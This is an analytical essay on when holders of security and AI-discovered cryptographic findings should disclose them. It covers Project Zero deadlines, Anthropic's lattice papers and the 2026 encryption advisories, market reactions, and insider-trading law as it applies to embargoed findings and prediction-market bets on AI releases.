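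Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known deadline, which gives a program's maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install it. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90, although a maker that is nearly ready can get up to 14 more days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

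Project Zero adopted those terms in 2021. In July 2025 it began a trial of early notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product, the report date and the date the 90 days run out. The notice gives attackers very little information. It lets customers see when a patch is due and whether it is late, but most safety findings come with no such date.

The best evidence that disclosure speeds repairs comes from a 2010 study by Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang. They used records from CERT, a US centre that collects reports of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a maker had a 4% chance of releasing a patch each week, disclosure would raise that to about 10% and cut the average wait from 25 weeks to 10. Makers also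 responded faster to severe flaws.

The study measured the effect of disclosure, but a deadline only threatens disclosure, and makers may respond less to a threat. According to Project Zero, makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This is encouraging, but the figures have no comparison group.

### When should the holder stop waiting?

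A 90-day deadline is a compromise covering very different flaws. For a single flaw, the holder can decide week by week whether to keep quiet. Waiting lets more users install a repair before attackers learn the details, but it also leaves users unwarned if someone else finds the flaw. The holder should wait another week only if the harm avoided by further repairs exceeds the harm someone else would do if they found the flaw, multiplied by the chance that they find it.

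Suppose another week of repairs would avoid 10 units of harm, and there is a 5% chance that someone else will find the flaw that week and do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 5 units, so the holder should wait. Once most users have the patch, another week might avoid only 2 units, and the holder should publish.

Deciding week by week whether to wait can give the wrong answer when the whole repair arrives at once. If a patch will avoid 60 units of harm but won't be ready for six weeks, waiting seems to bring no benefit in any of the first five. But the chance that someone else finds the flaw within six weeks is about 26%, so the expected harm from waiting is about 26 units. That is less than the 60 units the patch will avoid, so the holder should wait for it. The rule also assumes that users can act on a warning, for example by switching the software off. If they can't,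 publishing early does less good.

Suppose the first week of waiting avoids $10 million of harm, the second $9 million, and so on until nothing is left to repair after ten weeks. The expected harm from another finder stays at $5 million a week. The public does best if the holder publishes after five weeks, because a sixth would avoid only as much harm as it risks. A holder that earns money from secrecy will wait longer, even if it cares about the public's losses as much as its own.

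| Holder's weekly profit from secrecy | Weeks it waits | Cost to the public of its chosen date |
|---|---|---|
| −$3 million | 2 | $6 million |
| None | 5 | None |
| $3 million | 8 | $3 million |
| $5 million | 10 | $10 million |
| $6 million | Never publishes | Keeps growing |

In the payment example, the developer preserves $5 million of sales a week by staying silent. It would therefore wait ten weeks instead of five, earning an extra $25 million at a cost to the public of $10 million. A developer that gave the public's losses half the weight of its own would act as if its profit were twice as large, so $3 million a week would be enough to make it withhold the finding permanently.

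The table's first row describes a holder that loses money by waiting, perhaps because it wants publicity or has bet against the maker's shares. It publishes after two weeks, while many users are still exposed. A deadline only prevents a holder from waiting too long, so protecting the public from early publication also requires a minimum embargo.

### What if someone else has the same tool?

The rule depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15–20% the same year, using different data. Those rates are roughly 0.1% to 0.4% a week. If another finder would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting a week is less than half a unit, so it makes sense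 for the holder to wait for almost any repair.

Capable AI models may have made those estimates obsolete, because several developers can now search the same code with similar models. In November 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, code used in the firmware that starts most servers. Google found it too, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). One case can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that a company shouldn't assume a flaw it keeps secret will stay secret just because nobody has found it before.

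If the chance of rediscovery rose to 15% a week in the earlier example, the expected harm from waiting would be 15 units, more than the 10 that repairs would avoid. AI may also help makers write patches faster, which would shorten the period when delay is useful. Firmware is harder to patch quickly because server manufacturers have to adapt a repair for their own machines, and MadRobot reported that fixes for the EDK II flaw might take months. An early warning has limited value to server owners who can't install a fix yet, but a long embargo is risky when others can find the flaw with similar models.

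### Anthropic's lattice papers

Two sets of findings about cryptography tested these ideas in late 2026. The first concerned protection against quantum computers. Much of internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could. NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements called post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

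On November 16, Anthropic shared draft results about lattices, produced by unreleased Claude models, with independent cryptographers and the US government, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). The fullest account of the next two weeks is second-hand. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) is an AI-written summary of an article about remarks by Drake, who works at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a major cryptocurrency network. According to the summary, about 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results. Anthropic planned to publish on Wednesday, November 25, moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and finally settled on Monday, November 30.

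The rumours grew while the reviewers worked. Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) recounts that on November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" AI labs were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". The Guardian reported on the rumours on Saturday. On Sunday Elon Musk said, without offering evidence, that he had heard from a few people that a lab had broken RSA-2048, an older system still common on the web. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers it had seen no specific information about a practical threat.

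That Sunday, a review panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry also went public as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced it but said it was independent of the company. At that point its website didn't explain how it chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority, according to Otto (2026), *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The announcement was meant to calm speculation but seems to have added to it.

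Anthropic published four papers late on Monday. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of lattice problem behind both standards. Cryptographers had expected the number of steps in such an attack to grow exponentially with a quantity called the degree, n. With the new algorithm, it grows roughly as n^(log n). Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases an exponential number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512, but increases n^(log n) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

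Those numbers illustrate growth rates and greatly understate how much computation a real attack would need. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n fixed at 256 and get stronger by adding components, so they never reach the range where the algorithm has an advantage. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that attacking the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel called that scale "galactic", but it expected the attack to improve and recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. The other three papers strengthened the case for a slower kind of lattice system.

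No attacker could use the method, so there was little reason to keep it secret, and publication let other researchers look for improvements or errors. The two weeks of review make more sense as time for checking. According to Basis Desk, Drake said that before publication Anthropic lowered its estimate of the number of operations the attack needs from about 2^10,000 to 2^1,000. That was an enormous change, although both numbers are too large for the attack to be practical.

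The delay did have a downside, because people knew that something was coming but not what it was. Anthropic could have announced on November 25 that its findings concerned lattices and threatened no system in use. Like Project Zero's early notices, the announcement would have given attackers almost no help, and it would have countered the rumour about RSA.

### The weaknesses that the labs have not described

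On December 2, US officials revealed the existence of the other set of findings, which affects cryptography already in use. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect American systems, told operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". It did not name the companies or the systems.

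The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office issued a calmer joint statement, which concluded that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the weaknesses are hard to exploit today but endanger data that must stay secret for decades. The NSA noted that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

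Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the guidance. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning is "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Outsiders soon looked for clues in the NSA's advisory, which told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites use widely. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read its focus on smaller elliptic curves as a hint that someone had broken them. Most web connections use elliptic curves to agree on secret keys. Novaknown countered that no public evidence shows that anyone has broken the smaller curves.

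On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their work. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

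The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates. Both now plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner.

### How did the markets react?

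Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (2026) reports that the price fell into the $70s, then climbed as high as $107 on Monday, November 30. The shares closed up 15.86% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives a lower figure, but its time stamp is more than two hours before the New York market closed.

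The rise came before the papers were published. Reuters had reported that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, so investors didn't need inside knowledge to expect one. They also had news that chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed federal rules for AI and that the company had delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The Nasdaq index also rose 1.45%.

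The shares were holding their gains on Tuesday morning, after the papers came out, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*. The price should have fallen by then if investors had bought only because they thought Anthropic had broken RSA. On Thursday, the day after the government's warning, the shares rose about 9% to a record, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026). Investors may have taken both sets of findings as signs of how capable the company's unreleased models were.

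Bitcoin, by contrast, fell almost 14% on December 3 to its lowest price since August 2024, then recovered to $54,264.75, down more than 8%, according to the AFP report in The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures that depend on elliptic curves, so a weakness in those curves could let a thief spend other people's coins. Analysts also blamed expected interest-rate rises and a general reluctance to hold risky investments.

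The reaction two days later is easier to interpret because it was fast. Bitcoin had fallen further by then. Within three minutes of the joint statement, it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, according to Bitcoin Magazine figures in The Rupture Brief. Little else could have moved the price by 3% in that time. By mid-afternoon it had lost the gain. The companies had said there was no immediate threat, but did not say whether the weaknesses affected elliptic curves.

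### Who knew before the public?

Some Anthropic staff, about 20 outside specialists and the US government knew about the lattice results by November 16, two weeks before publication. The people who knew about the weaknesses in current systems included researchers at both labs and an unknown number of officials. The eight companies that endorsed the guidance did so on the day it came out, so some of their staff presumably knew that a warning was coming, even if they didn't know the reason for it.

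Word of the findings leaked. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers claiming to have seen them. Drake thought the leaks about the lattice papers were accidental, and blamed the size of the review circle and its use of Slack instead of an encrypted messenger.

Anyone in these circles could have profited. On December 2, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave bitcoin a 53.5% chance of falling to $55,000 by the end of the year, according to odds displayed by Basis Desk. At that price, 10,000 contracts would have cost $5,350 and paid $10,000 when bitcoin fell below $53,000 the next day. Nobody has publicly shown that any insider made such a trade, in bitcoin or in Anthropic's shares. The early rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't show it either, because the rumours were public.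 (Whether the law would allow such a trade is a separate matter.)

The missing discovery dates make it harder to rule out a conflict of interest. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and "in recent months" could mean before or after that sale, so outsiders can't check what the company knew at the time. There is no obvious sign that buyers overpaid because they hadn't heard about the weaknesses, since the shares rose to a record after the warning.

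### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The companies have a strong reason to withhold their methods, because publishing a working method now would help attackers until the mathematical system it breaks has been replaced. A software maker can sometimes send out a patch within days, but replacing a mathematical system means finding every program and device that uses it. The NSA warned that some hardware can't easily be updated and may need replacing.

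How long the secret can last is much less certain. The companies' deadline of mid-2027 is about 30 weeks after their statement. If someone else has a 1% chance of finding the weaknesses each week, the chance that they find them by then is 26%. At 5% a week, it is 79%. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged this risk when they wrote that American labs "are not the only research labs". The risk is a good reason to have warned people in December instead of waiting until the replacements were finished.

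Security researcher Soghoian (2026) objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people without solid information are panicking, and that panic is an expensive way to manage a big technical upgrade. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak freely, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. Novaknown similarly complains that people give a secret finding extra weight because they can't check it. Anthropic and OpenAI know which mathematics is weak and can start by replacing the systems that use it, while a hospital with limited staff has to guess which of its systems to replace first.

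Naming the affected systems would help attackers choose a target, but probably not by much. Only a few kinds of public-key cryptography are in wide use, and a capable adversary with its own AI models would try them all. The names would be very useful to thousands of organisations deciding what to replace. The case for withholding the names is therefore weaker than for withholding the methods, although someone who knew how easy the attacks were might reasonably disagree.

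Withholding the exact dates is harder to defend. A date might help a rival government estimate how capable a model needs to be to find the weaknesses, but a rounded date, such as the month, would reveal much less. The companies could also give the exact dates to an outside auditor. Otherwise the public has to take their word that they reported the findings "promptly".

Private interests in delay can remain even when the government is consulted. The NSA could use an unpublished weakness to read foreign messages, so it might gain from each week of secrecy. The US weighs such gains against public safety through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks is biased towards secrecy. In this case the NSA urged operators to abandon vulnerable encryption, which would reduce the value of any weakness it was exploiting. This is some evidence that the agency wasn't seeking secrecy in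 order to exploit a weakness, but its advice was aimed mainly at protecting American government networks.

Secrecy can also spread from a finding to the research that produced it. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had already made the labs stop AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. He thinks stopping this research is unwise and won't work. A week earlier, CIRG had urged labs to share which systems had resisted their attacks as well as which had failed. Knowing which systems resisted helps people choose replacements, and it tells attackers little except which targets to avoid.

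### Sharing with chosen partners

A developer can take a middle course between silence and publication by giving some defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Mythos on April 7, 2026, when it published a 244-page system card and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology partners access to the model. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

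Glasswing was more open than the handling of the December findings, because the public learned at the start that the model had a dangerous ability and could read how Anthropic had tested it. Partners also received the tool and could search their own software for flaws that Anthropic might never have looked for, while the lattice reviewers received finished results to check.

Giving only some companies early access harms those left out. If a payment company with access repairs its software while a smaller competitor has never heard of the flaw, thieves will turn to the competitor's customers. Partners also gain commercially. A security firm, for example, can prepare products and tell customers that it saw the danger first. The developer decides who gets these advantages, and it may prefer large customers or companies that won't criticise it.

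Each new partner adds a chance of a leak, so admitting everyone isn't a solution. If each partner has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given week, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% with ten partners and 63% with 1,000. Even restricted access can fail. Futurism, the site Tangermann writes for, has reported that a rogue group gained access to Mythos.

The best partners to tell early are those whose repairs protect the most other people, such as the maintainers of software that thousands of companies share. If ten maintainers can fix code used by 90% of shops, also telling 990 shops would greatly increase the risk of a leak and protect very few more customers. A developer choosing partners for commercial reasons might tell its ten largest customers instead.

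## May insiders trade on a finding, and does trading delay disclosure?

During an embargo, a few people know about a finding that will move prices when it comes out. In the payment example, one of them makes $200,000 by shorting the payment company's shares (betting that they will fall). Most people would call that cheating, but some lawyers and economists have argued since the 1960s that insider trading can do more good than harm. If they are right, such trading might bring safety findings out sooner than a developer would on its own.

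### The case for letting insiders trade

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that insiders who sell on bad news push the share price towards the company's real value before any announcement. Suppose the payment company's shares are really worth $80, and selling by people who know about the flaw lowers the price from $100 to $92. Someone who buys at $92 overpays by $12 instead of $20. Manne also thought trading profits were a good way to reward people who discover valuable things, since salaries rarely rise in proportion to a discovery's value.

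Dennis Carlton and Daniel Fischel developed the case in *The Regulation of Insider Trading* (1983). A company can sometimes do damage by announcing what it knows, and they argued that insiders' trades can convey some of the information anyway. A falling share price might alert investors to a problem at the payment company without showing thieves where to look. They also thought that companies and their staff could decide by contract whether to allow insider trading. If it costs shareholders more than it is worth to employees, the company can forbid it and pay higher salaries.

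That bargain leaves out the shops that use the software. Shareholders and staff might agree to keep a flaw secret for another month because neither group pays for the thefts. The contract argument is much weaker for safety findings than for ordinary business news, because outsiders bear most of the harm from withheld safety findings.

There is good evidence that insider trading makes prices more accurate. In *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (1992), Lisa Meulbroek used records from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to identify days when insiders traded illegally. Share prices moved about 3% more than expected on those days. Almost half of the usual rise in a target's share price before a takeover announcement came on days when insiders traded.

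Manne's argument about rewarding discovery has less support. Ross Levine, Chen Lin and Lai Wei compared patents across 94 economies from 1976 to 2006 in *Insider Trading and Innovation* (2017) and found that patenting rose after countries began to enforce their insider trading laws. One explanation is that outsiders put more effort into valuing innovative companies when they don't expect to lose money to insiders, which helps those companies raise funds. Countries often start enforcing such laws during wider reforms, so other changes may explain some of the increase, but the results don't suggest that discovery depends on letting insiders trade.

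### How trading can hold a finding back

Robert Haft pointed out in *The Effect of Insider Trading Rules on the Internal Efficiency of the Large Corporation* (1982) that news reaches senior executives through several layers of staff, and that people at each layer could stop to trade before passing it on. Executives would then decide later and with worse information. At an AI developer, the first layer might be a researcher who has noticed a strange test score and hasn't yet told anyone.

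Suppose the employee in the payment example can short only 1,000 shares a day without attracting attention, so the full position of 10,000 shares takes ten trading days to build. If the finding comes out after three days, the employee makes only $60,000. Keeping it quiet for seven more days adds $140,000. The employee can get those days without hiding anything, because rerunning the test or asking for a second opinion would look like ordinary care. If thieves are taking $1 million a week from the shops, the shops lose $2 million over those two weeks, ten times the employee's $200,000 profit.

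Once the employee has finished trading, they want the finding published immediately, even if the fix isn't ready. So trading can delay disclosure and then rush it. Someone who can finish trading in an afternoon, or who has no influence over publication, may not delay it at all. The risk is greatest when the same person can trade on a finding and decide how quickly it moves through the company.

Insiders might also cause the bad news they profit from. An engineer who has bet on a security incident has a reason not to fix a weak safeguard. Carlton and Fischel replied to this concern that managers work in teams, so colleagues would notice sabotage, and that a manager's future pay depends on a record of success. Their reply is reasonable for a chief executive, who would have to wreck a whole company, but less reassuring for a single engineer, who only has to leave the safeguard unfixed.

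Hayne Leland modelled the benefits and harms of insider trading in *Insider Trading: Should It Be Prohibited?* (1992). In his model, when insider trading is permitted, share prices are more accurate and higher on average, and companies invest more. Insiders and the owners of investment projects gain, but outside investors and people who have to trade because they need cash lose, and trading becomes more expensive. The total effect can be positive or negative, and is more favourable when companies' investment responds strongly to their share price. Safety findings are close to the unfavourable case, because the most valuable response to them is usually to fix the problem, not to change investment.

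### Do insiders trade while the public waits?

US public companies have four business days to report certain major events to investors on Form 8-K. In *The 8-K Trading Gap* (2015), Alma Cohen, Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts used more than 15,000 filings to study insiders' trades between the event and the report. The trades beat the market by an average of 0.42%. When insiders bought shares on the open market during the gap, they were right about the direction of the news more often than chance would explain.

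The average gain is small, perhaps because many of the trades were routine. The study shows that insiders profited from a delay the law already allowed, but not that they asked for a longer one. In 2020 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict trading during that delay, but the bill didn't become law.

Security breaches are closer to safety findings. In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley compared put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on companies about to announce a breach with those on similar companies that weren't. Both the number of puts traded and the number outstanding were unusually high for the breached companies before the announcement. The data couldn't identify the buyers, who might have been employees, hired investigators or the hackers.

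The credit agency Equifax discovered a huge data breach on July 29, 2017 and announced it 40 days later. In between, the chief information officer of one of its US businesses worked out that Equifax was the victim, sold his shares and avoided a loss of more than $117,000. Equifax had told a software manager that he was building a website for an unnamed client, but he also guessed the truth, bought put options and made more than $75,000. Both men later pleaded guilty to insider trading. Nothing suggests that either of them delayed the announcement, but the cases show that capable employees can work out a secret from little information, so telling staff that a finding concerns "a client" may not keep it from them for long.

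There is better evidence that planned share sales affect the timing of news. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans et al., 2018) studied the months in which chief executives became free to sell shares. Boards had set most of these dates years earlier, so current events couldn't have determined them. Companies released about 20% more discretionary news in those months and less in the months on either side. The increase came from good news. The study didn't measure how long companies held back bad news.

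### A short seller publishes the flaws

In 2016, a trade funded the disclosure of a safety finding. MedSec, a small security company, said it had found serious flaws in pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Without first telling the manufacturer, it took the research to Muddy Waters in return for a fee and a share of the profits. Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for betting against companies and then publishing critical reports on them, shorted St. Jude's shares and published its report on August 25. The shares fell about 5% that day.

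MedSec said it hadn't given St. Jude the usual private warning because it expected the company to bury the problem. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan then found that part of the published evidence didn't prove what Muddy Waters claimed, because an apparent crash could have had an innocent explanation. Security consultants hired by Muddy Waters supported its conclusions in October.

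In January 2017, 137 days after publication, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that the home transmitters used with the devices had vulnerabilities, and St. Jude released a patch for them. A software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the US followed in August. The FDA also sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, criticising how the company had handled an outside security assessment from 2014. MedSec therefore had some basis for suspecting that St. Jude would be slow to act on a private warning.

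The disclosure still burdened patients, who learned months before a fix was available that an attacker might be able to interfere with their heart devices. Muddy Waters reduced the danger by leaving out the details an attacker would need, and the FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. But Muddy Waters also advised patients to unplug their home transmitters, while the FDA told them to keep using them because doctors relied on the transmitters to spot heart problems. Nobody has a good count of how many patients wrongly unplugged their transmitters or lost sleep over the disclosure.

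The case shows that a trader with no access to the company can finance expensive safety research and has a strong incentive to publish it. It doesn't establish that betting against a manufacturer is a good way to get devices fixed, since a private warning with a 90-day deadline might have produced the same patches with less alarm.

### Keep the secret or trade on it, but not both

US law handles insiders differently. The leading case involves Texas Gulf Sulphur, the mining company whose cheap purchase of mineral rights Kronman defended. In November 1963 it drilled a test hole in Ontario and found extraordinarily rich copper and zinc ore. It wanted to buy the surrounding land before the owners learned of the discovery, so its president told staff to keep quiet and the crew drilled a second hole where they expected to find nothing. The company announced the strike on April 16, 1964.

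Meanwhile, some of the company's directors and employees had been buying shares. They and the people they tipped off went from owning 1,135 shares to 8,235, plus options to buy 12,300 more. The share price rose from about $17 in November to $36 on the day of the announcement, and reached $58 a month later.

In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason for secrecy, but held that its insiders couldn't trade until the public had the news (the "disclose or abstain" rule). It even found against a director who phoned his broker soon after the press conference, because the news hadn't yet reached most investors.

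The judges also said that whether uncertain news is material, or important enough to trigger the rule, depends on both the probability of the event and its likely size. A safety finding with a one-in-ten chance of cutting a developer's share price by 30% has an expected effect of 3%, so the need to repeat the test doesn't make it safe for an employee to trade on the finding.

The rule works well with a justified embargo. The developer in the payment example could stay silent for the six weeks the repair takes, and staff who obeyed the law would gain nothing by extending the silence to twelve weeks. But the rule doesn't require disclosure, so a developer whose staff never trade can keep a finding secret for as long as other laws allow.

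In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court extended the ban to people who do not work for the company whose shares they trade or for its shareholders. O'Hagan, a lawyer, made more than $4.3 million on shares and options in the food company Pillsbury after learning that a client of his firm planned to buy it. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's investors, but the Court held that he had committed fraud by secretly using information that belonged to his firm and its client. This approach is called the misappropriation theory.

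Someone who reveals a secret to expose wrongdoing is in a safer position. In 1973, former employees of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company was a fraud. He investigated and discussed what he found with investors, who sold more than $16 million of its shares before the public knew. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Dirks hadn't broken insider trading law, because his sources had spoken up to expose the fraud and hadn't sought personal gain. An AI researcher who leaks a finding for similar reasons could still be fired or sued over confidentiality.

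### Does the ban cover another company's shares?

The employee in the payment example trades the shares of a company that has no part in the developer's business. The SEC calls this shadow trading, and has won one case over it. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that a larger company was about to buy his employer. He bought options on Incyte, another drug company. Incyte's shares rose when investors heard about the takeover. A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. According to Freshfields, the court ordered him to pay $321,197.40, three times his profit, but refused to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

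He appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on June 11, 2026. No ruling has been reported. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* calls the theory a large extension of earlier law.

Much depends on a sentence in Medivation's policy that barred trading on confidential information in the shares of "another publicly traded company". The policy followed this with a list that included partners and competitors. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports Panuwat's argument that the list is complete and doesn't cover Incyte, because Medivation and Incyte made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge thought the word "including" meant the list only gave examples. One appeal judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another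 doubted several of Panuwat's arguments. Akin Gump thinks the most Panuwat is likely to get is a new trial. His lawyers also argued that upholding the verdict would let companies adopt vague trading policies, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*.

AI developers can adopt a trading policy without waiting for the ruling. Their models can affect companies in almost any industry, so a policy that covers only partners and competitors would miss the payment company. A policy against trading any security on confidential information from work would cover it, and staff would find it hard to claim they hadn't understood the rule.

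### May a developer trade on what it finds out about others?

The misappropriation theory protects whoever owns the information, and a developer that finds the payment flaw through its own lawful research hasn't misappropriated the finding. US law therefore generally lets it short the payment company's shares, much as a company planning a takeover may quietly buy some of the target's shares first. The developer would be liable if it traded after receiving the code under a promise of confidentiality, or if it lied about the flaw to push the price down. European Union law is stricter. It forbids trading by anyone who knowingly has inside information, whether or not they deceived its owner, though it can allow trading on research based on public data. It is unclear how EU law would treat a finding made by an unreleased AI model.

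A legal trade isn't necessarily a good idea, but it could fund research that Arrow expected companies to neglect. The dangerous-capability test described earlier costs $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the flaw, so the developer would need to expect a $20 million profit from finding the flaw to cover the cost of the test. If publication cut the share price by $20, the developer could make that profit by shorting a million shares.

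But suppose the developer warns the payment company first and publishes after the repair. The price might then fall by only $5. The same trade would earn $5 million, or an expected $500,000 before the test, so the developer wouldn't run the test. In this example the bet pays for the research only if the developer publishes before the shops are safe. Other software makers would also stop giving their code to a developer that did this.

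### Commodities, tokens and event contracts

A finding may affect the price of assets other than shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in commodity derivatives, and its Rule 180.1 forbids people to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty but lets them trade on their own confidential information. A grain company, for example, can trade on what it knows about its harvest, because these markets exist partly to let such companies protect themselves against price changes.

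US regulators treat bitcoin as a commodity, and the rule covers sales of the commodity itself. An employee who sold bitcoin after learning at work of a secret weakness in elliptic curves would therefore probably break the rule, though the developer that found the weakness might not if it sold bitcoin. Some other tokens count as securities, so the SEC's rules apply to them.

Prosecutors can also charge insiders with wire fraud, but an appeals court narrowed that option in 2025. They had accused a manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, of buying items that the site was about to feature on its homepage. The court overturned his conviction because jurors could have convicted him even if they thought the information had no commercial value to OpenSea. A developer's plans for a new product obviously have commercial value, but it is less obvious that an embarrassing test result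 does.

The CFTC's power over event contracts depends on whether they count as swaps, a kind of derivative. The CFTC says they do because their value depends on events with economic consequences, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading*. Appeals courts disagree about bets on sport. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected key parts of another court's reasoning in August 2026, and Giovanetto's *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge* describes a three-way split. The date a company releases a model has clearer economic consequences than a football match, so the CFTC's case is probably stronger for contracts on model releases.

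The authorities have brought cases without waiting for the courts to agree. The Google engineer charged in May 2026 allegedly bought more than 20 contracts on the company's annual search rankings before it published them. In April, prosecutors accused a US soldier of making more than $400,000 from 13 bets on a military operation he had helped to plan, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. The allegations in both cases are unproven. The soldier's case is the CFTC's first use of the "Eddie Murphy rule", which bars people from trading on confidential government information. The rule would also apply to officials who learn of a safety finding from a developer's report.

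Prediction markets have changed their position on insider trading. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (Gizmodo, *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*), an argument similar to Manne's. But in March 2026 Polymarket published rules against betting on stolen information or illegal tips, and against betting by people who can influence the outcome (Roberts 2026, *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*). Its competitor Kalshi had already fined a user who traded on information from a job with the YouTube star MrBeast.

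### Bets on OpenAI's releases

Before those rules came in, some people made suspiciously successful bets on AI companies. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets whose owners appeared to have inside knowledge of OpenAI. Gizmodo reports that 13 wallets bet $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser, and that all 13 were opened within 40 hours of the launch. The Information reported that four accounts made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

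A search for suspicious winners will also find lucky ones. If 500 new wallets each made a bet with a 10% chance of winning, about 50 would win by chance. The cluster of 13 is harder to explain by chance, but a rumour could account for it, and one person can open several wallets. The strongest evidence is the internal investigation that led OpenAI to dismiss an employee in February 2026.

The suspicious bets seem to be about dates, so they relied on what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge. But release dates can depend on safety tests. Suppose a market gives a model an 80% chance of coming out by June 15. A tester who has just seen it fail buys 10,000 contracts against that date at 20 cents each, and makes $8,000 if the release is late. Engineers might fix the model in time if she reports the failure today, but not if she reports it next week, so her bet gives her a financial reason to wait.

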